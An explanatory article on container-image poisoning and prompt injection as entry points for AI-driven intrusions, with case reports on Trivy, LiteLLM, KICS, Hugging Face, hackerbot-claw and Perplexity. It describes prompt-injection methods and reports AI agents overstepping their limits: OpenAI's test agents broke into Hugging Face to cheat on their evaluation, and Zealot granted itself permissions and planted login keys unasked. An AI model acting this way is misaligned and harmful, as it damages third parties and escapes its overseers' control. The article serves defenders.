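# Poisoned container images and prompt injection as entry points for AI-driven intrusion, and how to defend them

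## Container images, language-model applications and the first foothold

Initial access is the stage of an intrusion in which an attacker first gets into the victim's systems. *Initial Access*, an entry in the catalogues of attack methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists targeted phishing and weaknesses in public web servers as typical ways in. An attacker who succeeds gains a foothold, which is the first place inside those systems where they can run code or use credentials.

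The way organisations now build software has given attackers two other entry points. One is a container image that someone has tampered with. A container image is a packaged file system with settings, from which a computer starts a program. The other is a public application built on a language model, into which an outsider inserts hidden instructions. Either can begin an AI-driven intrusion, in which an AI agent rather than a person chooses and carries out most of the steps.

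### What a foothold is worth

An intruder usually has to go beyond the first machine they compromise to reach anything important. A container that resizes photographs may hold no secrets, yet it often has network connections to neighbouring systems and a workload identity, which is a cloud account that a running program uses automatically, without a stored password. Malicious code in the container can use the same account, so if the account can read every file store in the company, the intruder can too.

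Footholds also differ in how long they last. MITRE contrasts a valid account, which can give continued access, with a way in that closes when someone changes a password. An intruder therefore has reason to turn a fragile foothold into credentials quickly, and criminal groups have organised themselves around doing so. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. One group typically gets in through a low-effort trick such as a malicious advertisement, then hands over to another group that does the damage. The median time between entry and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection. Other attackers broke into software suppliers and used the access keys they found there to enter customers'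 systems.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) states that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the cases the company's investigators handled. The company sells security products, and "material role" can be read broadly, but the finding fits Mandiant's account of attackers who log in with stolen tokens. It also fits the intrusion that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes, in which an intruder started on one data-processing machine, obtained cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

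To judge how serious a foothold in a program would be, a defender has to determine what that program can access and on whose behalf it acts.

### How a container image gets built, named and run

A container image packages an application with all the software it depends on, so the same image can run on a laptop or on a thousand servers. Developers build it in layers, each of which records which files were added, changed or deleted. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives the example of a small Python application. The bottom layer holds basic commands and a package manager. The second adds Python, the third copies in the list of libraries the application needs, the fourth installs them, and the top layer holds the application's own code.

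Nobody can change a layer once it exists; a developer can only make a new one. When a computer starts a container, it combines the layers into a single view of the file system and adds a new directory on top, where the running program can write. If an administrator deletes a malicious file that came from the image, the file disappears only from that container, and the next container started from the same image will have it again.

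Few developers make the lower layers themselves. The recipe for an image usually starts by naming someone else's image as the base, and the new image includes everything in that base. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports a crawl of Docker Hub, the largest public registry (a server that stores and distributes images). The crawl found 12.7 million repositories with a total of 663.8 billion recorded downloads, or "pulls". Of these pulls, 60.6% went to 113 repositories. Alpine, a small Linux system that many developers use as a base, had 11.8 billion pulls, and images built on its layers had roughly 71 billion more. A flaw in Alpine, or a deliberate alteration, would pass into all of those images as their owners rebuilt them.

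A repository is a named collection of images within a registry. Users can identify an image in it by tag or by digest. A tag is a readable name, such as "latest" or "3.18", that the publisher can point at a different image at any time. A digest is a cryptographic hash of the image's contents, a long string that changes if the contents change. Different tags can refer to the same digest, and the same tag may refer to different digests from one day to the next without any visible change to the tag.

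The difference matters because of how machines fetch images. Many organisations use Kubernetes to run containers across a group of computers (a cluster), and Kubernetes' *Images* describes its default rules. If a configuration file names an image without a registry, Kubernetes uses Docker's public registry. If the file gives no tag, Kubernetes assumes "latest". Each time it starts a container from an image tagged "latest", it looks up in the registry which digest the tag currently points to. For any other tag, a computer that already has a copy of the image keeps using it, while a computer without one downloads whatever image the tag now points to.

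If an attacker moves the tag "3.18" to a poisoned image, machines with an older copy are unaffected, but a machine that joins the cluster afterward downloads the poisoned version. The configuration file is the same on both, so an administrator comparing the files would see no reason for one machine to misbehave.

Much of this fetching happens before any cluster is involved, in the build pipeline (often called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. A typical pipeline downloads a base image, adds the organisation's own layers, runs tests in further containers and sends the finished image to a registry, from which the cluster pulls it. Sending the image requires credentials that can write to the registry, so a poisoned image that runs inside the pipeline may gain the access needed to poison the next image.

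*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) points out that large organisations increasingly deploy software straight from registries instead of rebuilding it from source, so a compromise of a publisher's pipeline can spread unnoticed to thousands of systems. Rebuilding an image should in principle expose tampering, because the result ought to match the published image, but in practice the two differ for innocent reasons. Even Docker's official base images are not bit-for-bit identical when an outsider rebuilds them from the published instructions.

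### How a language-model application assembles its text

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation of it. A language-model application passes text from users or documents to such a model and acts on the output. The user's request is usually a small part of what the model receives. It follows the "system" text, standing instructions in which the developer states what the application is for and what it must not do. Many applications then search a collection of documents for passages related to the request and add the best matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

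Some applications also give the model tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database query, a web request or a shell command. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the result is added to the text for the model to continue from. A model that works in a loop like this is called an agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, repeated until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The survey lists the access tokens and database passwords an agent holds among the things an attacker might want from it. It advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and to check its output before executing it.

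When the model chooses its next step, it may be working from text written by the developer, the user, whoever wrote the retrieved documents, whoever wrote the web page a tool fetched, and the model itself. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers use special tags to mark each stretch as system text, user message, the model's own reasoning or tool output. Training is meant to teach the model to rank system text above user messages, and to use tool output as information without ever following instructions in it.

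But a tag is just more text, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Ye and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activity. They used ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in each kind of tag in turn, so that the classifiers could learn only what difference the tag made. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the right tags in place, the passages of reasoning scored 85% as the model's own reasoning. With all tags removed, they scored 83%. With the whole conversation tagged as user input, they still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. How the model, a small open one from OpenAI, classified the text depended on how the text sounded. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models.

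Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, that has largely been solved. A website that pastes a visitor's input into a database command can end up running whatever the visitor typed. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so the database engine cannot mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix is not possible for language models. A model only predicts the "next token" from the text so far, without separating instructions from data, so prompt injection may never be largely eliminated as SQL injection has been. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can persuade it to use the powers it has been given.

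### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C illustrates it with recruitment software that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds a line in hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter doesn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

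That is indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in content that the model reads. The candidate never uses the recruiter's software, and the recruiter, who does, is unaware that anything is wrong. The injection would be direct if the candidate typed the instruction into a chat assistant on the firm's careers page.

In this example the attacker gains nothing beyond an interview, because the software can only produce a score. If it also had tools to search the staff directory and send email, the same hidden line would be far more dangerous. David C describes the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker were given those tools directly. An injection into an application without tools can distort an answer, but it yields no foothold, because it gives the attacker nowhere to run code and no credentials.

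### The two entries in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, each with a code and a definition. It has separate entries for poisoned container images and prompt injection.

MITRE's *Container Registry* (AML.T0010.004), part of a wider group called AI Supply Chain Compromise, describes an attacker who compromises a victim's registry by pushing a manipulated image that overwrites an existing name or tag. People and automated build pipelines then pull the attacker's image. If the image includes an AI model, the attacker may have altered the model as well as the software around it. The definition covers a registry that belongs to the victim. An attacker who compromises a public repository instead can reach every organisation that pulls from it, which was the danger in the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that many pipelines run.

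MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0093) defines the technique as introducing malicious prompts into the victim's system through a public-facing application so that an AI will take them in later. That may happen when a RAG system indexes the text, a rule triggers an agent to process it, or an employee asks a model about it. Until then, the text can remain in the victim's system for a long time. It can affect several users and AI tools.

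The public-facing application in this definition does not have to be an AI product. MITRE's examples include email, shared documents and help-desk ticketing systems, and the text may even be inside a screenshot or scanned invoice that software converts to words. The application does not need a bug either. ATLAS covers attacks on weaknesses in an exposed program under a separate technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. A help desk that accepts a poisoned ticket is working as its makers intended, so patching it would not help.

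In ATLAS, MITRE rates both techniques "Demonstrated", one level below the "Realized" rating it gives the broader categories of AI supply-chain compromise and prompt injection. The lower rating probably reflects how few cases MITRE has filed under these two narrow headings, so it should not reassure defenders much.

### AI as the intruder and AI as the target

AI can be the intruder, choosing the steps of an attack, or it can be the target. Discussions of AI and intrusion often confuse these two roles, but either can occur without the other. A person using no AI can write a support ticket that hijacks a company's agent, and an AI agent can push a poisoned image into the registry of a company that uses no AI. MITRE's two definitions apply regardless of who or what the attacker is.

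Humans have carried out most intrusions so far. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. That judgement predates the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which an autonomous agent carried out. Defences at the two entry points are worth having whether the attacker is a human or an AI, since a tag pointing at the wrong image does the same harm whoever moved it. An AI intruder mainly changes how much time the defender has to respond after the break-in.

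Poisoned container images and prompt injection both depend on the victim's own automation accepting content that an outsider was able to write. A cluster looks up a tag and starts whatever image it finds there. A retrieval system selects a ticket because its wording resembles a question, then passes it to a model. No employee decides to let the content in, and neither a tag nor a close match in wording shows who wrote it. Once inside, both use the victim's permissions, the image through the container's workload identity and the injected text through the agent's tools.

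A cluster can use a container image's digest to confirm that the image it fetched is identical to one that somebody approved. A language-model application can't check support tickets this way, because each ticket is a new message with no approved version to compare it with.

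## How intruders run by AI have got in so far

Most public knowledge of AI-driven intrusions comes from a handful of cases, the earliest from November 2025. The cases differ in how clearly the entry point is documented, how much the AI did on its own, how fast it worked and whether outsiders can verify the account.

### An espionage campaign and a controlled test

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a state-sponsored group had used AI to run an espionage campaign. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, says the AI did 80–90% of the work autonomously, faster than any human team could. According to a wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets.

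Unit 42 treats the report as a turning point because the AI was operating the attack, whereas earlier attackers had used AI as an assistant. The percentage needs some care because it comes from the company whose product the attackers were using, and because a person who makes one decision in ten may still make the important ones, such as which organisation to attack. Unit 42 says the models found and exploited flaws in the targets' systems, but doesn't identify which flaw let the attackers into any particular system.

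The wiki entry mainly describes a campaign in which one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. That sounds more like an AI-assisted intrusion than one run by an AI.

Unit 42 built a system called Zealot to test whether AI could carry out a cloud attack from beginning to end. A supervising agent receives the goal and decides which of three specialist agents should work next. One specialist maps networks, one attacks web applications, and one uses stolen credentials to explore cloud accounts. Each specialist sees only the instruction the supervisor writes for it, while the supervisor keeps a record of every machine, credential and dataset found so far. Unit 42 found that agents without a supervisor were hard to control and duplicated or undid each other's work.

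Researchers ran Zealot on a virtual machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment where they had planted weaknesses. They told it to extract sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and left the method to its agents.

The attack went through four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** Zealot scanned its surroundings, discovered a neighbouring network and found a machine there running a web application.
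2. **Initial access.** The application was open to server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Zealot made it contact the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine collects the temporary credentials of its workload identity. The reply contained an access token.
3. **Enumeration.** With the token, Zealot listed the account's permissions and the available datasets. It chose one with "production" in its label, but the cloud denied it access.
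4. **Escalation and theft.** Zealot created a new storage area and exported the data into it. It then found that it couldn't read from that area either, so it granted itself the missing permission and took the data.

The last step worked because the account could change its own permissions, a mistake a human intruder could also have exploited. That fits Unit 42's conclusion that AI does not necessarily create new ways to attack, but speeds up the use of well-known ones. An agent that tries every combination also makes it riskier for a company to leave several small configuration errors unfixed on the assumption that nobody is likely to find and connect them all.

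Zealot occasionally needed human help. Its agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same steps until a person stepped in, and the network specialist agent would spend a long time examining an address that a human could see was irrelevant. Zealot also did things nobody had asked for, such as installing its own login keys on a machine it had taken over so that it could return later.

The test is limited as evidence about first entry because Zealot started on a machine inside the cloud. The researchers also knew a path to the data existed because they had built it, and they describe one successful attack without giving a success rate over repeated runs.

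### hackerbot-claw and the build pipelines

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public projects on GitHub, two of them owned by Microsoft and Datadog. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) reconstructs the attacks from the projects' build logs.

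Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub, and many projects have a build pipeline that checks each proposal automatically. In some of the seven projects, the pipeline ran the proposed code with access to the project's credentials, so the attacker could add a few lines to a script and the pipeline would execute them. In others, the attacker hid a command in the name of a file or a branch (a parallel version of the code). The pipeline pasted that name into a command line, and the computer ran the hidden command. According to its own description, the account searched for such errors with an index of 47 patterns.

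Sharma gives two figures for how often this worked, "at least 4 out of 7" targets in one place and at least six in another. The difference may be partly because the evidence is stronger for some targets than for others. The logs show the attacker's code running for three projects, but for Microsoft's and Datadog's the main evidence is an unexplained pause of about two and a half minutes in a step that should have finished quickly.

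The pace of the attacks varied. On awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed because of technical errors. The last two ran, and the final one sent the attacker a token that could change the project's code. At Trivy, the security scanner, the attacker stole a token during a pipeline run and first used it to write to the repository 19 minutes later. The attacker then made the repository private and deleted years of releases. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, said that people who had installed the scanner as a container image should not be affected, but poisoned Trivy images appeared later in March.

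hackerbot-claw tried an indirect prompt injection against ambient-code, a project that used Claude to review proposed changes. Claude was set to read a file of project instructions before starting a review. The attacker's proposal replaced that file with instructions to alter another file, save the alteration to the project and post a comment approving the proposal.

The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the attacker's instructions and warned the project's maintainers. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines, and the reviewer refused again. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

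The project's settings had made the attempt possible. Any GitHub user could start a review, and the pipeline had permission to change the code. But the maintainers had limited the model to a few commands for reading proposals and commenting on them. Sharma concludes that a deceived model still could not have altered any files. It could have posted the false approval, though, because it was allowed to comment.

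The main evidence that the intruder was an AI is the account's description of itself. A person using scripts could have made six attempts in 18 hours and left much the same trail. Sharma also works for StepSecurity, which sells a product for blocking such attacks. The evidence for how the attacker got in is stronger, because the build logs record what the pipelines ran.

### Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is much better documented. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and they broke in to look for ways to cheat on the test. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

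In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others, who spent the rest of the day creating accounts and asking for access to private datasets. Early the next morning the same agent discovered that it could upload a malicious dataset and make Hugging Face's server return private data. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to build on this, and by the afternoon one of them was running code on the company's servers.

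Hugging Face's account of how the agents got in, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets. A dataset's configuration specifies where the software should find the data. The agents wrote a configuration that pointed to files on the processing machine, and the software returned their contents, including passwords and access tokens. A filter checked the configuration for forbidden web addresses but ignored local files.

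The other weakness involved a template, which is text with blanks for a program to fill in. The agents put code in a blank and the program ran it, giving them their foothold inside a container in Hugging Face's production cluster.

Hugging Face calls both routes "injection vectors", but neither involved prompt injection (Callahan, 2026). Ordinary data-loading software mishandled the input, and no language model had to read it.

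Once inside, the agents spread mostly by using credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the times for the evening of 11 July. At 19:53 UTC the agents started a container with access to its host computer's entire disk, which gave them full control of that computer. They then ran their own programs on eleven machines. At 21:23 they used a key they had found to connect one of these machines to the company's private network. At 22:43 a single stolen credential made them administrators of several clusters, because someone had mistakenly put a shared account in the most powerful group of users and nobody had noticed.

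The intruders took less than three hours to get from one computer to several clusters. They also copied a signing key, which let them issue themselves valid identity tokens instead of stealing more.

One of the credentials gave write access to Hugging Face's source code. The agents used it to propose a change and see how the build pipeline responded. If they had gone further, they might have altered the container images that the company publishes. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code, and its published images matched their expected digests.

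Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. A low success rate hinders an agent less than a person, who might get tired or give up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent was inside the company for about two and a half days, which is consistent with it getting in on 11 July.

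The agents were also fairly cautious. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account, told Fortune that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder that wanted to do damage would have had the same access and would not have held back.

Breached.Company (2026) counts four independent accounts of the case, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, Wijk's team and JFrog, whose software the agents had passed through. The accounts agree on the technical findings and correct some early reports, which had described a single agent working over a weekend. Hugging Face first described two ways of running code, but clarified in its later account that one of them only read files.

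Some uncertainty remains because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, which the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that the intruding agents had falsified, although all the examples the researchers found were small experiments. These problems cast more doubt on what the intruding agents were thinking than on how they got in, which Hugging Face could check against its own server logs.

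### Perplexity and two other companies

In December 2026 the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to break into its systems. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to use advanced AI models through its Bedrock service. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, quotes the company as saying that none of the attempts reached its internal services, its credentials or other users' data.

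The agent mainly tried server-side request forgery, the flaw that Zealot exploited. Perplexity's product can fetch web links for its users, so the agent submitted links meant to make the server contact the AWS metadata service. When Perplexity blocked internal addresses, the agent wrote them in other number formats and hid them behind redirects. It also used domain names that pointed to a harmless address during the security check and to an internal one immediately afterwards. These tricks failed because Perplexity's software checks the address as it connects. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) quotes the technical details from Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

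The agent also tried to gain extra privileges and guessed at the names of secret files in cloud storage. Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups over 14 hours. None of the reports describes an attempt to use a poisoned image or prompt injection.

After some quiet exploration in late October, the agent began probing at full speed on 2 November and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Over the campaign the attacker used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, so that nobody could see the scale of the activity from any single account.

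Perplexity could see how the agent worked because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files on a server that anyone could browse. The files showed that the attacker was using Cairn, an open-source security-testing framework. A person sets the goal, and Cairn's agents record what they learn and give each other tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours and had up to 14 running at a time. Markovic reports that the agents marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends but later used 19 of them as starting points for new work.

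The files also pointed to break-ins at two other companies, which Perplexity did not name. At the first, the agent found an access token in a code repository's history. A developer had deleted the token from the current code, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take control of a customer's workspace. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's reporting, adds that the agent obtained AWS credentials there. At the second company, the agent reportedly broke into a demonstration environment and took stored passwords, Kubernetes secrets and AWS keys. It never got the Bedrock access it was looking for.

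ThreatRoundup also mentions that the agent searched published container images for keys developers had left in them. An image can therefore help an intruder even if nobody has tampered with it.

The evidence for the failed attack is stronger than the evidence for the successful ones. Perplexity could use its own logs and Amazon's to show what reached its systems, although it had an incentive to present its defences well. For the other two companies, it had only the agent's notes, which it warned might overstate what happened. Neither company has commented publicly.

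### How often the two entries appear

| Case | Way in | Poisoned image | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025 | Flaws in the targets' systems, details not given | None reported | None reported |
| hackerbot-claw, February–March 2026 | Badly configured build pipelines | No | Tried twice on one project, failed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | No | No |
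| Perplexity, October–November 2026 | None; request forgery and guessing failed | None reported | None reported |
| Two other companies, same attacker | Leaked token at one; unclear at the other | None reported | None reported |
| Zealot (controlled test) | Request forgery | No | No |

In these accounts, AI intruders got in through old weaknesses: a leaked token, a poorly secured pipeline or a program that did not check its input carefully enough. None got in through a poisoned container image, and prompt injection failed both times an intruder tried it. An organisation worried about AI intruders would be unwise to neglect the old weaknesses in favour of newer ones.

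There are too few cases to say much about how common each way in is. Leaving out the espionage report, where the way in is unclear, and the controlled test, there are three separate attackers: hackerbot-claw, OpenAI's agents and whoever was running Cairn. None of them got in through a poisoned image. But if 30% of AI intruders did, three chosen at random would still include none about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so poisoned images could be quite common.

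These cases are also not a random sample. They came to light because hackerbot-claw advertised itself as an AI and worked in public, the Cairn user left a server open, and OpenAI had transcripts of its own agents. An intruder that left no such evidence might never appear in a list like this, or might appear as a human. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reviews the early Hugging Face disclosures and three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. Siddik grades both sets of reports as preliminary and says that neither shows how often such events recur.

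At Trivy and at Hugging Face, the intruders got in without using a poisoned image, but they obtained credentials that let them change the company's source code. Such credentials may be enough to poison the next image the company publishes.

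## How container images are poisoned, and how to pin a trusted one

An attacker who wants other people to run a poisoned image has to put it somewhere they already download from. The attacker can steal a publisher's upload credentials, or take over the publisher's build pipeline so that it produces the poisoned image. Some registries let anyone upload, so the attacker needs no credentials. An attacker can also publish an image under a name that resembles a popular one, or poison a base image and wait for other developers to build on it.

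A careful reader has a fair chance of noticing a look-alike name, but little chance in the other cases, because the image has the right name and comes from the right address. Poisoned images of this second kind reached users of Trivy and KICS, two security scanners that companies run in their pipelines, in 2026.

### Trivy

Trivy scans code and images for known flaws. The pipelines that run it often hold credentials for cloud accounts and registries, which a poisoned copy of Trivy could steal. The compromise began in late February, when hackerbot-claw stole an access token from Trivy's own pipeline.

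On 1 March Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, disclosed the theft and started replacing its credentials. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company missed some that still worked. GitHub's advisory on the attack, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that the replacement took a few days and that Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, which may have helped the attacker. A pipeline passes its secrets to the code it runs, so an attacker with an old token that could still change that code could collect each new secret as it arrived.

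At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker used one of the project's automated accounts to start the release of version 0.69.4. The attacker had altered the pipeline's first step, which fetches the source code, so that it also fetched malicious files from a domain with Aqua's name misspelled. The attacker had also switched off a check on the finished program. The pipeline then built the poisoned scanner and published it to Docker Hub, two other registries and several download sites.

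The malicious code never appeared in the main branch of Trivy's source, so reviewing that branch would not have revealed it. People who built Trivy from that branch got a clean program.

The poisoned version still scanned for flaws, but as it did, it also collected cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and the keys engineers use to log in to other machines, and sent them to the attacker. Aqua discovered the attack at about 20:38 and had removed the release by about 21:42, a little over three hours after it became available.

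On the same day, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, a ready-made pipeline step that runs the scanner. These tags label source code, but a publisher can move them as easily as image tags. The attacker copied the original author, date and description onto each malicious change, so the history looked normal at a glance. However, some changes dated 2021 were built on code from March 2026.

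Three days later the attacker used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials to upload images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Aqua's repository, bypassing the pipeline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* reports that neither had a matching release on GitHub and that the "latest" tag pointed to 0.69.6. The images stayed up for about ten hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) explains that Docker Hub could not distinguish these uploads from Aqua's normal activity because the credentials were genuine.

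The malware was labeled as a tool of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems. Aqua considers this plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but warns that the label could be a false flag. Aqua also treats the February theft and the March releases as one attack. Different people could have carried them out, since stolen tokens can be passed on.

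### LiteLLM, twice

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets an application call more than a hundred AI models. It stores the keys for all the model providers a company uses, so an intruder who takes over one LiteLLM server may get every key.

In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM as Python packages. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that CloudSEK, a security company, attributed them to LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installing the poisoned Trivy. The security team of PyPI, the main Python package index, also concluded that the attackers had stolen the publishing token through Trivy, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

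The link to Trivy therefore has better support than the estimates of the damage. CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines were affected, although the packages were available for only 40 minutes. It describes these figures as reconstructed exposure, so they may include pipelines that could have installed the packages but did not, and they still need independent verification.

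A second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October, also poisoned its container images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at the company had put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the keys in it, but never revoked the master key.

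The attacker used the key on 10 October and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. They used it to run code in internal pipelines and steal two engineers' tokens. They then tried to make the release system fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. When they couldn't get the change approved, they used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule.

A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule anyway.

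The poisoned release appeared at about 11:40 UTC. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had frozen the Python package by 13:23, but the images stayed up until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. The affected image tags included "latest" and "main-stable", so choosing "main-stable" over "latest" gave no protection.

The security company Wiz estimated that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. Nobody has identified the October attacker.

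### KICS

KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx, checks the files in which engineers describe their cloud systems and clusters. At about 12:35 UTC on 22 April 2026, an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials. The attacker overwrote five existing tags and created two new ones, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026).

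The overwritten tags were "latest", "alpine", "debian" and two tags for version 2.1.20. The new tags were for version 2.1.21, which had no matching release in the scanner's source repository. The main tags for both versions pointed to the same malicious digest. A company that avoided "latest" and requested 2.1.20, which it may have used for weeks, would still have received the malware on its next download.

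The poisoned KICS still worked as a scanner, but it also encrypted its results and sent them to the attacker. Those results were worth stealing because KICS reads configuration files, which often contain passwords, the names of cloud resources and details of how systems connect.

Docker was monitoring the image repository, and the new image triggered a review within about half an hour. Reviewers found no matching release. The image's build record named an unfamiliar source repository created only the day before, and the upload came at an unusual time for Checkmarx. Docker quarantined the image repository based on the combination of these signs. WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, a listing for a conference talk about the case, gives a longer time, probably because the 83 minutes run to a later point in the response.

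Docker says only a small number of users downloaded the malicious images. The monitoring shortened the attack but couldn't prevent the upload, because the attacker had logged in as the publisher.

### How common the openings are

*Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports that the security company Trend Micro scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but didn't require a login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) also appeared to accept uploads. The data probably date from 2024, since the researchers compare "this year" with 2023.

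Trend Micro used registries' responses to web requests to judge whether they accepted uploads, without uploading anything. Another researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded at 3,719 (81%), which suggests that Trend Micro's figure is realistic. The registries in the Trend Micro study also held 1,453 different AI models. About half were in the ONNX format, which has no built-in check that a model is unaltered, so an attacker could change how a model behaves and put it back under the same name.

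A registry that requires a login may have bugs in its login checks. The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw Lets Attackers Read and Overwrite All Private* (2026) covers two flaws that Red Hat disclosed in November 2026 in Quay, registry software that companies run themselves. The first let an outsider add their own signing key to Quay's trusted keys and then overwrite any image. Quay allows anonymous access by default, but turning that off did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could use any ordinary account instead. The faulty logic had been in Quay since its first public version. The second flaw let one customer of a shared registry obtain another customer's upload tokens.

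Docker Hub had a flaw, CVE-2026-105445, from 26 August 2024 until 30 September 2026. *Docker Hub Security Advisory* (Lechner, 2026) explains that when a user converted a personal account into an organisation and named another user as its owner, Docker Hub transferred the old account's access tokens to the new owner without changing the tokens' secrets. An attacker could therefore create a token, convert the account and name a victim as owner. Because the attacker still knew the secret, they could then use the token to access Docker Hub as the victim. Docker Hub did not ask for the victim's consent or notify them.

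With such a token, an attacker could upload images under the victim's name. Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of learning about it. The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw That Let One User Push Images* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed about 304,000 uploads made with transferred tokens and found no evidence of abuse. In most cases the same person or team owned both accounts. Where Docker could not confirm that, it examined only the public images it considered riskiest. Widespread abuse is therefore unlikely, but the review could have missed a single careful attacker.

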